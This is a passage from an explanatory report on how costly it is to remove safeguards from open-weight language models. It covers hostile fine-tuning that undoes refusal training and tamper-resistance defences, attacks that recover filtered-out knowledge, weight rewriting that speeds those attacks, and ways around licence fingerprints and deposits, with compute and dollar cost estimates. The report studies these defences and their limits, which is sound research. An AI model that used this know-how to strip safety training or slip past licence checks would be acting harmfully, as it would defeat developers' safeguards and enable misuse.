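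The team also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced average harmfulness under deliberate attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10, yet average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

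Some defences did slow a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps. After the team tuned a defence called Booster against that attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B was 0.07 instead of 0.56. No tuned defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. Such a defence might still stop a casual user or prevent accidental removal of safety training.

In a more limited set of trials, larger models were no safer. With only 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a harmfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These trials covered just two large models and one or two kinds of attack, too few to establish that removal gets easier as models grow.

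TamperBench shows that removal is possible but doesn't report what it costs. If each of the 40 variants took as long as one of Feng and colleagues' runs, the whole search would use 40 to 73 GPU-hours, or about $120 to $220 at the assumed price of $3 an hour. This rough estimate covers the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and it is close to the budget that Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023.

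### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues asked whether defences survive an attacker who persists for longer. They surveyed 15 defences and grouped them by what each tries to deny the attacker. "Anchoring" defences, such as TAR, try to keep the model from becoming harmful. "Self-destruction" defences let the model become harmful but try to make it lose its general abilities in the process. Despite their name, Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models belong to the anchoring group.

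The survey also found that the 15 defences use only four basic training objectives, which some of them combine. The developer can

- train the model to keep refusing when small disturbances alter its weights or internal calculations;
- scramble the internal patterns that harmful requests produce, so that fine-tuning has less to work with;
- rehearse a short attack and penalise its success, as TAR does; or
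- link harmful and harmless behaviour, so that learning the first damages the second.

All four defences assume a limited attacker. A model that tolerates small disturbances may fail after a large one, and simulating a few of the attacker's training steps does not cover what happens after thousands. The developer has to settle these assumptions before release, while the attacker has the defended weights and can choose how long to train them. Training the defence for longer does not help much, because the attacker can also train for longer.

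To test this, the team applied six of the defences to each of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples, going through them three times, at each of three settings. This made 72 runs, and they took 21 measurements during each. They ran the same attack on the undefended models for comparison.

In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 under the most aggressive setting, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

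The count of 72 out of 72 is less conclusive than it sounds, because it includes any increase, and the smallest, 0.022, is too small to matter. The outcomes also varied considerably, as these four runs under the most aggressive setting show. Capability is the share of correct answers on a 600-question test.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
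|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely in this run, since the attacker got a model that was more harmful and more capable than the one released. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse under attack, but it reduced capability by only about seven points. On Qwen3, VAA left the attacker with a nearly useless model. On Zephyr, VAA resisted the attack throughout, but the defended model's capability score was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so honest users also got a less capable model.

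In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same range of training text as in the undefended model. This suggests a locking factor not far above 1, though Zloczower and colleagues do not calculate one. A defence with a factor of 10 would have delayed the rise until the attacker had done about ten times as much training.

The study's limits could make the defences look stronger or weaker than they are. Each run used a single random seed, and none of the six defences works by scrambling internal patterns. The attack was ordinary and did not target weaknesses in a particular defence, so a determined attacker might have done better. However, the attacker trained repeatedly on the same 9,000 examples, and the results do not show whether VAA on Zephyr would have survived more training or a different dataset.

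### Why a number of steps is not a price

Papers on tamper resistance usually report how many steps of fine-tuning a defence survived, but the computing time per step depends on the size of the model, how many examples the attacker processes at once and how many weights each step changes. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, one run of 100 steps took 1.83 GPU-hours, while a run of 2,500 steps in an earlier study took 0.43. The most demanding steps therefore took more than 100 times as much GPU time as the least demanding, before adjusting for differences between the processors.

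Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At $3 per GPU-hour and the highest GPU time per step in Feng and colleagues' figures, 1,000 steps cost about $55. A defence that withstood 10,000 steps, far more than outside testers have confirmed, would add about $550 to the attacker's computing costs. A defence would have to withstand about 1.1 million steps for computing alone to cost $60,000, the amount a company spent unlocking the model in the earlier invented example.

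Data could be more of an obstacle than computing, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data hinders attackers. It seems to matter little for removing ordinary refusals, because public datasets of harmful questions and answers already exist. Zloczower and colleagues took their 9,000 examples from one of them. Data might be harder to get for a specialised subject where only a few experts could write correct answers.

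Surviving a number of steps of one attack also does not establish the price of removal, since a cheaper attack may exist. To show a price, researchers would first have to specify the levels of harmfulness and general ability that the attacker wants the model to have. They would then continue the attack until it reached that target, instead of stopping when the budget used to design the defence ran out. Zloczower and colleagues make a similar recommendation, citing advice from research on fooling image classifiers that testers should check whether doubling the length of an attack makes it more successful.

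The paper would also need a complete bill:

removal price = GPU-hours over all attempts × price per GPU-hour + cost of data + cost of skilled labour

The same team should attack the undefended model with the same effort and report that cost too. Dividing the cost of attacking the defended model by the cost of attacking the undefended one gives the locking factor, and subtracting gives the cost the defence added. If attacking the undefended model costs $5, even a locking factor of 100 adds less than $500. People who didn't design the defence should also test it, because its designers have little reason to look for the cheapest way past it.

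Finally, the paper would have to compare the price of removal with that of the cheapest alternative. For refusal training, the alternative may be an altered copy already published, another model that refuses less, or instruction tuning from the pretrained version. The developer can prevent the last of these by keeping the pretrained version private, or can filter the pretraining data so that the pretrained version never acquires the restricted knowledge.

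## Models trained without the restricted knowledge

A few good examples unlock a password-locked model, and a short training run undoes refusal training, because in both cases the knowledge is still in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the restricted subject out of the training text, so that the finished model has nothing to unlock. Anyone who wants the model to know the subject then has to train it on text that contains the missing facts. This is the work described in the original claim, fine-tuning on a significant amount of data.

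### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training text

The main experiment comes from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train a language model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal. They worked with a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, which they measured with a public multiple-choice test. Their filter has two stages:

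1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the restricted subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed without any further check.
2. **Classifier.** A small model, fine-tuned to recognise the subject, read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training set.

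In tests, the keyword stage caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier reduces these false alarms but misses more of the relevant text.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of better-quality text with more science in it. The main comparison is between an unfiltered model and two filtered ones. For the "strong filter" model, the team discarded everything the keywords flagged, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of the second-phase documents. For the "weak filter" model, they used the same web text but applied the classifier in the second phase, discarding only 5% of the documents there. All three models trained on the same number of tokens.

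The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any attack. On both tests of the restricted subject, guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject, choosing from a list | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Restricted subject, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
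| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Filtering hardly changed general ability, apart from an unexplained gain on LAMBADA. On the first test of the restricted subject, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, even though the team had removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. On the second, they did about as well as guessing. The unfiltered model also had little restricted knowledge to lose. It scored 43% on the first test, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a free model of similar size, scored 64.6%.

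Filtering added little to the developer's computing work. The full two-stage version added 0.83% to the arithmetic of training, but this figure excludes work done on CPUs and understates the job. Filtering used 80 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train one model. However, a developer can filter a collection once and train many models on it.

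### Ten thousand steps of hostile fine-tuning

To attack the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 research papers about the restricted subject. Each model trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. According to the team, the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as unfiltered models with safeguards added after training.

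These models' safeguard also withstood accidental removal. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia articles did not improve their knowledge of the restricted subject. The same fine-tuning quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of restricted text. Hossain and colleagues had likewise found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles can disturb a safeguard that suppresses knowledge, but it cannot teach a model specialist facts that are missing from the articles.

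O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with ten earlier papers that tried to recover similar knowledge. The table shows three of these: Łucki and colleagues' paper, which ran the longest earlier test; the original TAR paper; and Qi and colleagues' re-evaluation of TAR. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Test | Different examples | Examples per step | Steps | Examples processed |
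|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| TAR | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Deep Ignorance | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Deep Ignorance took 20 times as many steps as the TAR paper but processed only 2.5 times as many examples. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because the figures for earlier papers are maximums that may come from different experiments. These figures also measure how long the testers trained, which can be much longer than the defence lasted.

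The 10,000 steps are likewise how long the test ran. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point and warn that a different attack might work better. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result less favourably, as showing that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance.

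### The computing costs less than $200

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For the whole attack, that gives

6 × 6.86 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations.

During pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' H100 processors averaged 558 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the attack would take one processor about 6.2 hours. Maiwald and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $4 an hour, so the computing would cost about $25.

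The rule of six leaves out gradient checkpointing. O'Brien and colleagues used checkpointing in pretraining and measured 8.32 operations instead of six. At that rate, the attack would take 8.7 hours and cost $35.

The recorded times are similar. O'Brien and colleagues write that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer processor. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four fine-tuning runs against a model, and estimate that a single run adjusting all the weights costs about $50 at $5 per H200-hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170.

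Building and applying the two-stage filter took the owner about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 20 times as many as the attack. Even a model 100 times larger would cost the attacker only about $2,500 to fine-tune, if it needed the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", and that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

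### Most of the expense is in the data

O'Brien and colleagues expect high-quality data to be the main obstacle. Their own attack used an existing research collection, so its cost did not include making one. That collection belongs to a family of datasets and tests, some on other subjects, that together cost more than $200,000 to create. From this they infer that an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort. At $20,000, the data would cost 800 times as much as $25 of computing and more than 100 times as much as $170 of computing.

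The $200,000 is only a rough guide. It includes writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. But the collection covers a fairly harmless subject, and dangerous material may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues say that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it. A model might get most of the benefit of the 24,453 papers from a few hundred well-chosen ones, or an attacker without specialist knowledge might spend the money on the wrong papers.

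The cost of retraining a model limits how much any restriction, including filtering, can cost an attacker. At $4 an hour, the 15,632 GPU-hours for one of these models would cost about $63,000. An attacker who retrained on unfiltered web text would not need to collect special material, because the restricted subject is already scattered through that text. Filtering a model of this size therefore cannot cost an attacker much more than $63,000, however scarce the research papers are. The limit is far higher for a leading model.

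An attacker would look for another model first. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is free to download and scored almost 30 percentage points higher than the filtered models on the restricted subject. Even when the data needed to teach a filtered model that subject is scarce, the scarcity deters an attacker only while no comparable open-weight model has learned it.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Documents on harmless subjects can contain a few sentences about a restricted one, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for restricted knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document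 filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap grew with model size.

The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knows when its developer publishes it, not the effort needed to teach it medicine. Rathi and Radford's figure for resistance to hostile fine-tuning is much smaller, with filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

A developer can also use the discarded text to push the model away from the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps with one reversed step on medical documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

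| Defence | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the tokens needed by 20 in the larger model, with little effect on general text. It did some harm to performance in biology, the closest subject, but document filtering alone had a similar side effect. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false information about the restricted subject to the training text, but this did no better than filtering alone.

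However, a factor of 20 adds negligible financial cost here. Training on 2.09 million tokens would take about 23 seconds on one H100, by the rule of six and at the processor speed used above. Document filtering alone would delay the attacker by about one second.

A hundred thousand tokens is also about 1/3,000 of the 305 million in Deep Ignorance. The two studies measured success differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical prose, which it may learn to do largely by picking up vocabulary and style. Deep Ignorance tested whether the model could answer factual questions, and its figure covers the whole attack, including any training beyond what was necessary. The models also differ in size, so neither number is a general estimate of how many tokens it takes to undo a filter.

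### Does the resistance come from missing knowledge?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Rosati had earlier shown how an informed attacker can undo locks that slow down training. For this paper, the team retested the Deep Ignorance models after rewriting some of their weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which requires no data or training. The rewriting leaves a model's answers unchanged but alters how quickly it learns.

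After 293 training steps, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly, the unfiltered model 68.9%, and the rewritten filtered model 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model in a different way made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance is an artefact of how the weights represent the model, and that filtering itself may provide little or no resistance.

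This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, although with only three runs of each, the difference could be due to chance. The headline comparison is also between a filtered model chosen for speed and an unfiltered model in its original form, though an attacker could try to speed up either. And an attack of 293 steps is very short compared with one of 10,000.

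The experiment does add a reason to distrust counts of training steps. Rosati and colleagues also construct a simple model that contains no information about a task and still learns it in a single step, so missing knowledge does not guarantee slow learning. They accept that filtering can be useful. The damage to deterrence is limited because a faster attack saves mainly on computing, which was already the cheap part, and rewriting the weights does not supply any missing facts.

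### When the data is public

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the missing data is easy to find. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. The models had up to three billion parameters, and their training data left out viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others.

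Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. The computing needed rose steeply with model size, from at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a 650-million-parameter model to between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ for the largest. It could therefore become an obstacle for much bigger models.

These prices exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this exclusion reasonable because most of the data is public. Filtering therefore deters best when the restricted facts are scarce or scattered. When they sit in a well-organised public database, an attacker can undo the filtering with little more than a download and an evening of rented computing. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the owners of dangerous datasets may also need to control who can obtain them. Their results give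 some support to this, since the models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well.

Even so, the curation and filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release, according to a list of AI safety research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The contributors also call for developers to share filters for weapons-related text. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

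### Restrictions that filtering cannot enforce

A user can supply the missing knowledge along with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the restricted subject and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, because they could still read and reason about text. Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has the right passage may not gain much from the model. However, the user needs only that passage, whereas the fine-tuning attack needed thousands of papers.

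Filtering also does little against behaviour that requires no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted hostile fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and a few examples in the prompt made it misbehave more easily. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Filtering would therefore not prevent many of the uses that licences prohibit, such as harassment, which most developers in Klyman's survey banned.

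A developer cannot enforce a licence fee by leaving text out of the training data, because a company that owes the fee wants the same model as one that has paid it. The same applies to a ban on commercial use, or on using a model's outputs to train a competitor.

A developer could get round this by publishing a filtered model and selling a complete one. For example, a general assistant might be free to download, while the version with medical knowledge costs money. Maiwald and colleagues mention a training method that could produce both versions at once by confining knowledge of one subject to a small set of weights, which the developer can delete before publication. A customer unwilling to pay would have to buy or collect medical text and fine-tune the free version. But, as with DLR-Lock, if one copy of the complete weights leaked, everyone else could avoid that expense.

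## Fingerprints, deposits and legal penalties: deterrence when removal is cheap

Neither refusal training nor filtered training data can make a company pay a licence fee. The owner can instead leave the model easy to run without permission and punish those who do so. The removal cost R in the earlier condition for deterring a single user is then close to zero, so deterrence depends on the expected penalty, p × L. OML 1.0, the tested version of the OML format, takes that penalty from a deposit, while an owner who holds no deposit has to rely on the courts.

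### How OML 1.0 catches unreported use

OML 1.0 applies to hosts, meaning companies that run a model and offer it to the public. Oh and colleagues call the access "semi-open" because a host must sign an agreement before it can download the weights. The system works as follows:

1. The owner fine-tunes the model on a secret set of fingerprints. Each one pairs a question, called the key, with a response that no other model is likely to give.
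2. The host signs the licence and puts a deposit in escrow.
3. For every customer's question, the host asks the owner's platform for a signed permission string. The platform records the request and charges for it.
4. People called provers pose as customers and send the host some of the secret keys.
5. If a prover receives the secret response, the platform checks whether the host has a permission string for that question. A host without one has used the model without reporting it, and loses the deposit.

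A host can skip the third step and the model will still answer. The permission string also protects honest hosts, who can show it if someone falsely accuses them.

Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the owner learns of a violation only after it has happened. That is enough to collect a fee, which the host can pay late, but not to prevent a forbidden use. A fingerprint also shows only that the host ran the model, not what its customers did with it.

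### The chance of detection

Suppose a host leaves a share α of its queries unreported. It cannot tell a prover's question from a customer's, so it chooses at random. A single probe misses the violation if the host happens to report that query, which has probability 1 − α. All n probes miss it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With 100 probes, a host that hides 5% of its queries has a 99.4% chance of being caught, and one that hides 1% has a 63.4% chance. Catching the second host with 99% probability would take 459 probes. These probabilities do not depend on the host's total traffic, so 100 probes work as well against a service with a billion queries as against one with ten thousand.

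The formula assumes that every fingerprint still works. If only a share s of them still produce the secret response, α becomes α × s:

| Share of queries hidden | 100 probes, all fingerprints working | 100 probes, half working |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 39.4% |

It also assumes that the host hides queries at random. A host that under-reports only for long-standing clients, and reports everything from strangers, might report every probe.

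### How large the deposit must be

Let F be the total fee that the host owes for the licence period and D the deposit. A host that hides a share α of its queries saves α × F. If it keeps that saving even when caught, honest reporting is the better choice only when

D > α × F / [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

With the $200,000 fee from the earlier invented example and 100 probes, the deposit must exceed about $3,155 to deter a host from hiding 1% of its queries, $10,060 for 5%, and $200,000 for all of them. The required deposit rises because a host that hides more than about 5% is almost certain to be caught, so hiding more increases its savings but barely increases its risk. The owner has to plan for a host that reports nothing, so the deposit must exceed the entire fee.

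An owner who can stop the host as soon as a probe succeeds needs much less. Suppose the probes are evenly spaced over the licence period. Between one probe and the next, the host saves α × F/n, and the chance that it is still undetected after i probes is (1 − α)ⁱ. Adding up the savings over the whole period gives

expected saving = (F/n) × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

The expected loss is D × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]. The bracket is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

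D > F/n

That comes to $2,000 in the example, however many queries the host hides. If only half the fingerprints work, it comes to $4,000.

The difference between $2,000 and $200,000 therefore depends on whether the owner can stop a host after catching it. OML 1.0 gives the owner no technical way to do this, because the host already has the weights. A dishonest host could give up its deposit and keep serving the model, perhaps under another company's name. The deposit would then be a one-off price for the weights, and it would deter the host only if it exceeded all the fees the host could avoid over the model's useful life. Honest hosts would have to deposit the same amount, which could exclude small companies.

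### How many fingerprints a model can hold

The owner can use each fingerprint only once, because proving a violation reveals the question and response to the host, which can then easily train the model to forget them. The number of fingerprints therefore limits the number of probes.

Adding fingerprints can damage the model, since learning many strange answers makes it forget other things. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier techniques allowed at most 100 fingerprints. Strings of random tokens do less damage, but a host can recognise and refuse them. Ordinary English questions with unrelated English answers look natural, but a model can hold only a few hundred such pairs. Oh and colleagues instead choose responses from just outside the model's set of most likely words. These are unusual enough to identify the model but close enough to its normal behaviour to do little harm.

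Cheng and colleagues report that a model with about seven billion parameters held around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. When they fine-tuned fingerprinted models on a standard dataset, as a host might do for its own business, roughly half or more of the fingerprints survived in models that started with up to 2,000. Oh and colleagues say their method can embed tens of thousands of fingerprints, and that about 4,000 survived fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 of the randomly paired English phrases. Both sets of results come from people developing the product.

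Even the lower figures are enough for one host. With 1,000 probes and half the fingerprints working, the owner would have a 99.3% chance of catching a host that hides 1% of its queries. With more hosts, each would need either a share of the same fingerprints or a separate set.

Fingerprints have an advantage over refusal training because the host doesn't know what to remove. Somebody who strips out refusals can check the result by asking a forbidden question, but a host has no list of the secret keys to test. Oh and colleagues strengthen their fingerprints by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning while they embed them, as in TAR. They say that if a host fine-tuned the model until every fingerprint was gone, the model would also lose a lot of its performance. The survival figures from Cheng and colleagues come from ordinary fine-tuning, however, so they are little evidence of whether fingerprints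 would survive a host's deliberate attempt to remove them.

### Private users, cooperating hosts and strangers

Provers can test only services they can query. If a bank runs the model only for its own staff, provers cannot query it, so the chance of detection is close to zero however many fingerprints the model contains.

Giving each host separate fingerprints creates another weakness, because hosts that compare their copies may be able to find the differences and recognise the probes. Oh and colleagues list such coalitions as a possible attack and say that the original OML paper contains solutions.

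The deposit also does not deter somebody who never paid one. If a host leaks its copy, a stranger can run the model without having signed anything. Separate fingerprints would help the owner trace the leaked copy to that host if the copy turned up in a public service. The owner could then take the host's deposit, but the stranger would still have the model.

An owner may be able to recognise a copy even without fingerprints. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes a test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena that checks whether one model derives from another by querying both. Across more than 600 models, its precision was 90 to 95%, so 5 to 10 of every 100 models it flagged were unrelated. A positive result may justify an investigation, but it is weak grounds for a financial penalty.

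### Does copyright cover weights?

If copyright protected model weights, their owner would have a claim against anyone who copied them without permission, even someone who had signed no contract. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright law probably doesn't protect weights.

Henderson and Lemley's first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised "creative control" over a work. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of weights in the file. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer's role to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, as the Office does for people who write prompts. Developers can train a model to favour a political viewpoint, for example, but they do not choose the individual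 weights.

The second reason is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley also do not think a developer can claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Developers mostly do not own that data, and collecting whatever is available online involves little creative selection.

The case for copyright in model weights rests on a comparison with ordinary software. US courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Somebody who downloads a weights file makes an exact copy, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This difference seems real, but a judge could still decide that a model is close enough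 to software. In March 2026, Yuskeselieva wrote that software licences may well have legal effect on weights and that courts had not ruled otherwise.

The program that runs the model has a stronger claim to copyright. That gives the owner little control, though, because users can usually run the same weights with other software.

### What a contract can reach

Without copyright, an owner depends mainly on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Owners can easily establish agreement in US courts. Meta and Stability AI, for example, require users to click to accept their terms before downloading from the official source. But other people often upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and anyone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

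A claim under a valid contract can still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, since otherwise a company could use a contract to regain control that copyright law is meant to deny it.

Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the terms sold with a software package, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the parties to it. Many courts have followed it. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying. In 2024, a federal judge in California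 went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, ruling that X could not use its standard terms to create a private copyright system.

The prospects for an AI licence therefore depend on the term that the owner wants to enforce. The table summarises Henderson and Lemley's assessment.

| Licence term | Prospects of a contract claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for use | Best, since a promise to pay usually survives preemption | The wider view of preemption in *X Corp.* |
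| Ban on harmful uses | Mixed, but better for specific terms that have little to do with copying | A court may still see the term as control over copying |
| Ban on training competing models | Worst | Preemption, and rules against restricting competition |

Contract law and deposits are thus both most useful for collecting fees. A deposit spares the owner from suing and proving a loss, but it may still be challenged in court, because US contract law generally does not enforce an agreed sum that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. To deter people when the chance of detection is low, the penalty has to be much larger than the unpaid fee, and that is when a court is most likely to object.

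Laws against hacking are unlikely to penalise people for removing a model's restrictions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing access they lawfully have. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a filter from a model already in one's possession is misuse of this kind. Trade secret law offers little more protection, since it allows reverse engineering and the owner has published the weights.

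### Anti-circumvention law and weak locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits people from getting round a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and from making or selling tools for doing so. A separate provision on measures that restrict copying or other uses prohibits only the tools, not getting round the measure.

Under the section, even a lock that is easy to break can count as an access control. A measure qualifies if, in normal operation, a user must apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to access the work. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to qualify. Someone who spends $50 to remove a lock could therefore face a much larger legal penalty.

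But the section covers only locks that protect a copyrighted work. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, a lock that protects only weights isn't covered. The lock must also control access, and anyone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model already has access to all of it. Refusal training limits the model's output but doesn't hide any part of the file. Henderson and Lemley add that refusals are so fragile that users sometimes remove them by accident, which makes them a poor fit for the legal definition.

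The Copyright Office took a similar position in 2024, when it considered whether AI researchers needed an exemption from section 1201. It decided they did not, because bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, was not circumvention.

Some of the locks described earlier would fit the definition better. A user needs a key to run a model with encrypted weights, as in Deep-Lock or on secure hardware, so the encryption controls access. DLR-Lock does not control access, since anyone can run and copy the locked model. In both cases, the owner would still have to show that the model contains something copyrighted.

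The EU's counterpart, Article 6 of its 2001 copyright directive, protects technical measures that guard copyrighted works. It also covers measures that guard databases protected by a separate EU right, which has no US equivalent. This gives an owner in Europe one more argument, though it is unclear whether model weights would count as a database. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2021 article by Begoña Gonzalez Otero that raises similar doubts about copyright in machine-learning models under EU law.

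A licence can also include its own ban on circumvention, as LG's EXAONE licence does. Such a clause doesn't depend on section 1201, but it binds only those who accepted the licence.

### The enforcement record

After Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, the company sent copyright takedown notices to have unofficial copies removed. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

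At the end of 2024, no model developer was known to have sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. The only known penalties were account suspensions. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. People can run an open-weight model without an account, so its developer can't penalise them this way.

People have violated the Stable Diffusion licences by using the models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the developers have not sued them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images. That case rested on California's business law, so its outcome does not depend on whether the licences are enforceable.

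Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers have a strategic reason to stay out of court. Many of them collected their training data from websites whose terms forbid it. A developer that argued for strict enforcement of such terms could strengthen the cases against itself, and if it lost, it could set a precedent against similar licences.

There is little sign that this has changed. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 law firm guide for companies, describes current AI litigation as largely about whether developers may train on copyrighted material. It names no case in which a developer enforced an open-weight licence, but it is a short checklist, not a survey of court records, so such a case may exist.

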